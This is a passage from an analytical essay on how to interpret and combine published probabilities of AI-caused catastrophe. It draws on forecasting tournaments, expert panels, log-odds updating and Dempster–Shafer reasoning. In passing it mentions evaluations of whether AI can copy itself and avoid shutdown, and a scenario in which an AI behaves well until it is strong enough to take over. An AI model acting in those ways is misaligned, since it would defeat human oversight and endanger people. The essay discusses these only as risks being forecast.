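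A later project removed some of those obstacles. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

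The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's small drop had little to do with the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their figures, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

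Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the stalemate. This is stronger evidence than Field's survey against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found instead that the groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

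The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative one with someone who gives an existential catastrophe 25% and expects a certain finding with a probability of 20%. If the finding appears, their figure will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Averaged by their probabilities, the two must return the starting figure:

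0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether evaluators would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain regardless of anything they thought they could learn by 2030.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including very low human well-being, the median was 30% among skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. Two speakers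 whose figures for 2100 differ a hundredfold may therefore agree that AI is dangerous in the long run, and a listener could check by asking each for an estimate over a longer period.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also had questions with early deadlines, and by 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual result on four AI benchmarks (tests of what AI systems can do).

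| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying the four ratios between the columns, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence for the AI experts' view of progress. If the results amount to a single test, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

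Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among climate experts. The climate experts, who did worse on both questions, weren't the same people as the AI experts. But experts in a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when it advances quickly.

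Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but still showed no sign of beating the rule of extending the trend.

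Forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear connection with their beliefs about long-run risk, and the correlations were close to zero. This is the most important finding for judging a p(doom), because it means a reader can't choose between 0.38% and 3% by siding with whoever did better on the early questions.

Skill may still be relevant despite this result. The participants were all fairly good and differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions on several subjects give a noisy measure of skill, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. More of the questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative than accuracy over two or three.

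### The 2026 panel

Newer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. The forecast in the last row does not depend on a progress scenario and comes from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

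| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | – |

Extinction would almost certainly count as such a catastrophe, so the median expert's figure for AI extinction by 2050 should be at most about 2%. Hubinger's minimum is five times that, even though it covers a narrower event and a period that ends 14 years sooner. These experts answered only a few months before he did, so news since 2022 doesn't explain the whole gap.

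The panel's 10% by 2100 is conditional on very rapid progress by 2030 and refers to an event that most of humanity could survive. It will probably still appear in headlines as support for figures like his.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute has compared unlike figures. It introduced the panel's 0.3% and 2% by contrasting them with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it described as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei's figure, from September 2025, was the chance of things going "really, really badly", with no deadline.

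Panelists are also sometimes asked an unusual question. An early survey asked them to predict what the panel would conclude in future, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as plain probabilities. It corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's 2026 question about AGI still has this form. The median expert gives an 80% chance that more than half of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as the chance that it will exist.

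LEAP's experts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader there noted that a score of 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

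In a spring 2026 survey, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

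Superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. By the time of that survey, superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks in 2028 and had a median date for AGI of 2047, while the experts' dates were 2030 and 2050. Anyone who dismisses superforecasters because they expected slower progress than the experts did in 2022 is relying on an old result.

### Why short-run accuracy may not carry over

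Forecasters become calibrated by learning from their errors. Someone who predicts elections finds out within months whether her 70% was too high, and adjusts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because this feedback comes too slowly and earlier events that could stand in for the final outcome are hard to find.

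Survival teaches almost nothing, because it favours a 1% forecast of extinction over a 10% one by only 0.99 to 0.90. If a reader trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand, their trust in the lower one should rise from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

To favour the lower forecaster by 20 to 1, the reader would need 32 unrelated questions on which the two disagreed in this way and the event did not happen (1.1^32 is about 21), but extinction is only one question.

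Very small probabilities are hard to test even with many questions. If a forecaster correctly assigns a 0.38% probability to each of 100 unrelated events, there is a 68% chance that none of them happen. If the true probability of each event is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none happen. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about politics and economics, where the probabilities of interest are much larger.

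Questions with short deadlines can also reward a habit of expecting little to happen, even if that habit fails over longer periods. Predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone with this habit will do well on a question with a two-year deadline, but will also give a low probability to extinction by 2100 whether or not the danger is low, because the habit produces that figure without any special knowledge of AI.

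Looking at smaller disasters may partly solve the problem. The Institute now runs a dashboard where AI models forecast AI-caused harms of many sizes, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from those we can observe, whether of money or of lives. He reports that the models give AI a less than 0.5% chance of killing about a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050.

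The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely it was that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. People will still be alive to score those forecasts, and if such events come much sooner than predicted, the forecasts of larger disasters will look too low.

This works if a catastrophe would be a larger version of earlier accidents. Some people fear a different kind, in which a very capable AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. On that view, a decade of only small losses is weak evidence about the risk, and even perfect forecasts of those losses would give us no particular reason to trust the same forecasters about a catastrophe.

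AI forecasters, like human ones, may be less reliable on AI risk than on traditional forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes them as equal to or better than the top humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. In a test about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which matters here because many estimates of doom are conditional on someone building superhuman AI.

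### A tested record against knowledge of the field

A speaker in an interview usually has no forecasting record, so it seems odd to prefer their figure to the median forecast of people who have one. The tournament participants beat the educated public by a wide margin, answered a precise question, and gave written reasons that others could challenge. Superforecasters were also as accurate overall as specialists on questions in the specialists' own fields, perhaps because they could read what the experts wrote.

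The forecasters do seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and a defender of higher risk estimates can say that they therefore shouldn't be trusted to rule out catastrophe by 2100. But that mistake doesn't show that they also misjudged the danger.

You can roughly correct a forecast using the forecasters' own conditional answers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers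 then ran the comparison, they found that it already had. So part of the condition for the 1.5% figure was true when the experts gave the 0.3% figure.

The superforecasters' figure for AI extinction by 2100 also rose, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. A reader who thinks they expected AGI too late can move some of the way towards 1%, or a little past it if AGI arrives much earlier than 2070. To reach 10%, the reader would have to think the superforecasters misjudged the danger of advanced AI as well as when it will arrive.

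"Good forecasters say 0.38%" is too simple a summary, because some people with excellent records think the danger is greater. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that several of the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. One of them was the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members in 2022 gave a 25% probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happens before the necessary AI exists. However, a takeover is a wider event than extinction, and only 13 members answered.

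Respecting forecasting is also consistent with rejecting every figure for extinction. Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that the problem with forecasts is specific to existential risk from AI, where nobody can build a useful quantitative model. On their view, a panel's 2% is a better account of what informed people think than a podcast guest's 20%, but it is hardly any better as a guide to what will happen.

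### The speakers' own records

Most people who give informal estimates have also made other predictions that readers can now check. Such people generally have a poor record. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the Institute's chief scientist, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in a 2005 book that they did worse on average than simple rules such as extending the recent trend, and that the better-known ones tended to be less accurate. Many pundits avoid such a test by staying vague. Harford invents an expert who says a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" without defining a crisis or setting a date.

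Predictions about AI have often included dates. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and current predictions looked much like ones that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom mention this tendency to say "in 25 years or so", whatever the year, before reporting that their own respondents gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2040, which was then 27 years away.

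The last two years look different. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

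Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he also scored his own forecasts and concluded that his numbers for the end of 2026 had been too low. Other forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a coding test on which the best score began at 72%. Some forecasters expected it to be near 90% at the end of 2025, but it was well below that.

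To build a record for one speaker, a reader should collect every dated claim they can find before looking up any outcome, because speakers and their admirers tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to predict the economy with ideas from Newton's physics. His forecasts didn't work especially well, but he built his reputation by heavily advertising the successful ones.

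Even a complete record of someone's forecasts may be weak evidence of their skill. In 2011 Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, if no global catastrophe halted progress. People will soon be able to score that forecast, but a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so one such forecast can't show whether he is a good forecaster. Ten forecasts at 80% or 90% would be much better evidence.

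Todd scored claims about what AI can do, and a good record on those supports only part of a p(doom). An executive who has been right about the speed of progress deserves some trust on whether superhuman AI will exist by 2036. But the calculation also needs the probability of catastrophe if such AI exists, and nobody has a record on that. Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20% for a catastrophic outcome, with no deadline, began with a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. A good record on AI progress would support that 50%, but it would not test his probabilities for an attack and for a successful defence.

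## Decide how far the number should move your own estimate

If you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and a researcher says 15% about the same event, period and condition, you could ignore the researcher, adopt the 15%, or move part of the way. The choice depends on how good the researcher's *testimony* is, meaning a statement you have to take partly on trust because you can't check it yourself. A neighbour who says it's raining has probably looked out of the window, but nobody can observe the future of AI, so the quality of the researcher's testimony depends on what other evidence it is based on.

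### What the speaker knows that you don't

Some speakers have evidence that outsiders lack. Evan Hubinger presumably knows of experiments that Anthropic hasn't published. But much of the case for his "more than 10%" is public, including the point that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence. If your 2% already took that into account, you mainly learn from his post that it worries him more than it worries you. That is some reason to move your estimate, because he works on the problem full time, but a new experimental result would be a stronger one.

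You should also ask whether the speaker would have given a different figure if the evidence had been different. Suppose you think advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Clara made up her mind years ago. There is a 90% chance that she calls the risk high if control is hard, and an 80% chance that she does so if control is easy. When she calls the risk high, your probability that control is hard should rise from 50% to only

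0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 53%

David follows the experiments closely. There is a 60% chance that he calls the risk high if control is hard, and a 10% chance if it is easy. The same words from him should raise your probability to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 86%

A speaker who has changed their figure for a stated reason is more like David. For example, three people in the 2023 project's concerned group lowered their figures because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention.

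Other figures depend mostly on the speaker's modesty. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines Ed, who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes. When a friend asks him for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because he thinks going lower would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is too high by a factor of 700. He would probably have said 5% about any danger he knew little about, so his answer is useless as evidence about Yellowstone. An interviewer whose guest gives 5% for AI can test for this by asking about an unrelated danger. If the guest says 5% again, with no better reason, the first answer is weak evidence about AI risk.

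### Who gets heard, and who gains

You rarely hear from a random sample of experts. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 30%. A producer can easily find one of the 80 for a reassuring interview or one of the 20 for a frightening one, and could still find someone who says 30% if only five researchers did. A guest who says 30% therefore shows you that some researchers hold that view, but not how many.

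Surveys have a similar problem because people choose whether to answer. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its December 2024 survey replied, and the mean answer to its general question about extinction was 18.3%. If the other 90% would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone would be

0.10 × 18.3% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.3%

The 5% is invented, and the people who didn't reply could just as well be more worried than those who did.

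Experts' estimates may also be high because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a 2022 competition, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss the subject. Their average estimate was a 23.2% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if someone invents artificial general intelligence, with no deadline. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert averaged 39.1%. Bates attributes the gap to selection, arguing that only people who find AI very worrying would put in the time to become experts. If that is right, much of the gap existed before they became experts, so their expertise didn't cause it. It helps to know what a safety researcher believed before entering the field, and which findings have changed their mind since.

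Speakers may also gain from giving a high or a low figure. As titotal points out, AI safety researchers may want to believe they are saving humanity rather than just fixing software problems. Executives may want to impress investors or reassure regulators. Whatever their job, people may also avoid information that would leave them feeling doomed, or assume the future will resemble the present, and both habits lower their estimates.

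Such an interest is a reason to give the figure less weight, but not to believe the opposite. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her word supports his guilt to a degree of 80%. The remaining 20% is the chance that her statement is worthless, which would leave the jury knowing no more than before, so it doesn't support his innocence. Likewise, if you learn that a chief executive profits from sounding alarmed, you should move back towards the estimate you held before hearing them, but not below it.

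### One update, step by step

You can express your judgment of the testimony as a *weight* between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the speaker and 1 means adopting their figure. It's best to do the calculation in odds, because evidence multiplies odds. An observation that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false triples the odds of the claim, whatever they were before. Taking the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, turns this multiplication into addition, so you can move a fraction of the distance towards the speaker:

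new log-odds = own log-odds + weight × (speaker's log-odds − own log-odds)

Your 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and its natural logarithm is −3.89. The speaker's 15% is odds of 3 to 17, or −1.73. The gap is 2.16. At a weight of 0.2, you add 0.43 and reach −3.46, which converts back to odds of 0.031 and a probability of 3.0%. At a weight of 0.5, you add 1.08 and reach −2.81, which is 5.7%. (If you moved the same fractions of the way in plain percentages, you would reach 4.6% and 8.5%.)

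Without a reason for the weight you give each estimate, you could choose any answer between 2% and 15%. One way to justify the weights is to count how many equally well-informed, independent views each estimate represents.

| Weight | New estimate | What could justify the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | you had already allowed for the speaker's view, or they would have said 15% whatever the evidence |
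| 0.2 | 3.0% | your 2% already combines four views as good as the speaker's |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | your 2% is a single view as good as the speaker's |
| 0.8 | 10.3% | the speaker's view is worth four of yours, perhaps because of private evidence |
| 1 | 15.0% | the speaker knows everything you know and more, and reasons at least as well |

A good record on related forecasts can also support a higher weight, though nobody has a record on extinction itself.

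titotal considers the uncertainty in these estimates so high that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, which would put everyone's weight near zero. In one survey that the post cites, AI experts' probabilities of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. With a spread that wide, most of the answers must be badly wrong. This is a good argument against a weight of 1, but your own 2% is an estimate of the same kind and may be just as wrong. To justify a weight of zero, you would need a reason to trust yourself more than the speaker.

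### Five speakers and three averages

Suppose five people answer the same question with 0.01%, 5%, 15%, 50% and 95%, which is roughly the spread of published figures. The mean is 33% and the median is 15%. A third method is the *geometric mean of odds*. You convert each figure to odds, multiply the odds together, and take the fifth root because there are five of them:

(0.0001 × 0.0526 × 0.1765 × 1 × 19)^(1/5) = 0.112

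Odds of 0.112 correspond to a probability of 10%. Averaging the five log-odds gives the same result. The next table shows how much each answer changes if one speaker's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original five | Lowest says 0.0001% | Highest says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Median | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10% | 4% | 20% |

The mean is the right choice if you believe that one of the five estimates is correct but have no idea which, because each then has a one-in-five chance of being correct. The two highest estimates contribute 29 of the 33 points, and whether the lowest is 0.01% or zero makes almost no difference.

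The median protects you against careless or exaggerated answers, but it doesn't reflect how far the other figures are from it. It would still be 15% if the top two speakers had said 16%.

The geometric mean of odds is suitable when people are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence and their errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. Someone who says 0.01% is claiming to have very strong evidence, and using this method means taking that claim at face value. Without that speaker, the other four estimates combine to 39%.

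*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, defends the mean partly because of that sensitivity. One unreliable person in a group of five can move the mean by at most 20 percentage points, but can move the average of the log-odds by any amount. The post also shows that averaging log-odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get a third. Averaging the log-odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%.

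Readers of the post replied with cases where the mean fails badly. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader described a case with the same ten numbers where the outlier is right. The question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether the outlier is mistaken or better informed.

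One reader also ran a simulation in which forecasters watched the same evidence unfold, but each stopped at a random moment. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme and best forecasts, so averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities. The same reader reported that log-odds averages and medians also beat the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. People could check which method worked on those questions because the outcomes were known, but nobody can do that for human extinction.

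For AI risk, the mean seems easier to defend than these results suggest. Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree because they expect different kinds of AI, not because one has watched the same evidence for longer. You may well think that one of them is roughly right, but you don't have to give every speaker equal weight. If you think the 95% speaker is half as likely to be right as each of the others, the mean of the five falls from 33% to 26%.

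None of the three methods works if the speakers have separate evidence. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so the two together divide them by nine, and the right answer is 10%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Any average would give 25% in both cases. To combine two speakers' estimates correctly, you need to know their starting estimates as well as their final ones.

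### When speakers share a source

Most people who give a p(doom) have read many of the same arguments, and often each other's figures. titotal describes how a consensus can start from a single guess. A prominent thinker writes a report on a new danger and puts the risk at 5%. A few colleagues read it and settle near 5%, and everyone else concludes that 5% must be the moderate position because so many clever people hold it. If the first thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position.

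Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what happens when sources make related errors. Together, such sources give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every speaker is equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. The equivalent number of independent speakers is then

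n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the actual number. For five speakers with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.5. The table also shows 39 speakers, as many as the popular online list of p(doom) figures had in autumn 2026.

| Correlation between errors | 5 speakers are worth | 39 speakers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

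At a correlation of 0.6, even a million speakers would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones. Once you have heard two or three people from the same circle, you learn more from one person outside it than from dozens more inside it.

Correlation between speakers' errors also limits how far a group should move your estimate. Suppose your own estimate of 2% counts as one independent view, and averaging five speakers' log-odds gives 15%. If the five were independent of one another, they would get five-sixths of the weight and move your estimate to 11%. If their errors correlate at 0.6, they count as only about 1.5 views, and your estimate should move to about 7%.

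Nobody can measure this correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing how wrong each speaker was. You can make a rough guess by tracing each figure to its source. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% on *Newsnight* answered a question about Hubinger's figure, so the two should count as little more than one estimate, while five newspapers that report Hubinger's post should count as exactly one.

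### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

Bates argues that any single average misleads when estimates range from far below 1% to near certainty. Bates borrows the method from a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, and explains it with an example from Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

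To apply this idea to AI, Bates asked respondents for a probability for each step in a version of Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument. Multiplying the six average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied those six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean was 1.6%. The results lean low because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and 100% on the last step leaves the total there.

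The main objection is that 1.6% is not the probability of a catastrophe. The aliens example averages a number of civilisations, but here the quantity being averaged is itself a probability. If a coin flip decides whether we live in a world with no risk or one with a 20% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and 10% is the right figure for betting or buying insurance. In Bates's results, 5% of worlds have a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone add at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. Bates acknowledges that the plain mean of the simulations is much higher than the geometric mean, but doesn't think any single average should get much attention.

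Mixing different people's answers can cause another problem. If an optimist gives 20% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 95% to each, their answers multiplied together come to 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If you instead choose each step's answer at random from one of the two, the totals average only 3.6%, because nearly every combination includes some of the optimist's answers. Mixing answers this way is reasonable if their disagreements about the six steps are unrelated. If a single difference in outlook explains all six, it makes more sense to keep each person's answers together.

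Treating linked steps as independent can produce large errors. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who gets through the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help him in the later ones.

Bates's distinction between kinds of world is still useful because it suggests asking a speaker who says 15% whether they think the risk is about 15% however AI turns out, or are torn between 1% and 40%. In the survey, answers about whether a misbehaving AI could grow powerful enough to take over were among those that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Someone who is torn should be able to say what evidence would settle that question for them, and you can watch for the same evidence.

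### Belief and Plausibility

Two people can say 25% with very different amounts of evidence behind them. Lohn proposes reporting two other quantities that would show the difference. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Any gap between the two represents ignorance. Both come from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory.

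Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know one side has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1. They are certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and

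probability = C / (C + N)

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 6% | 76% | 20% |

The experts in the top two rows would both say 25% in an interview. One claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is largely a matter of chance. The other has very little evidence, and it points against catastrophe by three to one.

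The bottom two rows show what happens when you don't fully trust an expert. Someone who says 20% and admits no ignorance has the view [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If you consider them only 30% reliable, you multiply the 0.2 and the 0.8 by 0.3 and assign the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. As with Mrs Peacock, your doubt reduces the support for both sides.

This helps explain why experts can seem further apart than they are. Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 project, whose initial estimates were about 0.1% and 25%, could have the same Belief, 0.05%. The sceptics' view might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups hold these views. The reasons they gave suggest that they disagreed about both kinds of evidence, but nobody asked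 them the questions needed to find out.

The same distinction matters a great deal when you combine experts. Suppose two independent experts say 15% and 20%. If everything else is ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%

If everything else is evidence against a catastrophe, the standard method, Dempster's rule, gives

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 4.2%

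A listener who knows only the two percentages can't tell whether the experts together should be more worrying than either alone, or much less.

Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but to add two questions:

1. How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it won't?

### Why keep a single probability

An interviewer could ask the extra questions in a minute. Replacing the probability altogether would be harder to justify. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had more practice with probabilities. The various rules for combining experts' judgments can also give different and sometimes paradoxical results. In the example with 4.2%, a rival method called Yager's rule treats the conflict between the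 two experts as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

The formula for turning the three numbers into a probability is also flawed, because it gives 100% (0.2 / 0.2) for an expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.2, 0, 0.8]. For the expert in the table, it gives 20% both before and after you discount them to 30% reliability, so you can't use it to decide how far to move from your own 2%. If you use 0.3 as the weight in the log-odds calculation, you move to 4.1%.

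A single probability also commits the speaker to more than a Belief and a Plausibility do. If an expert reports a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, almost nothing could show that they were wrong. Any poorly understood danger will have a high Plausibility. Lohn thinks such high figures might prompt governments to act, but they could also prompt action on dangers that barely exist. Someone who says 25% has at least rejected 1% and 90% as estimates, and you can compare their figure with other people's or offer them a bet on an earlier step.

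The answers to Lohn's questions are most useful for choosing the weight. If a guest says 25% and then describes strong evidence on both sides, including some you hadn't heard, a weight near 0.5 may be reasonable. If the guest says there is hardly any evidence either way, their 25% gives you little reason to move from your 2%, and the guest should expect to change that estimate as soon as some evidence arrives.

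## Decide what the number can be used for

A number can be good enough for revising your own estimate but far too weak to base government policy on. Moving your estimate from 2% to 4% after an interview does no harm. A government that acts on the same interview may ban a product or spend billions, and it has to justify this to people who don't believe the figure.

### The case against using the figures in policy

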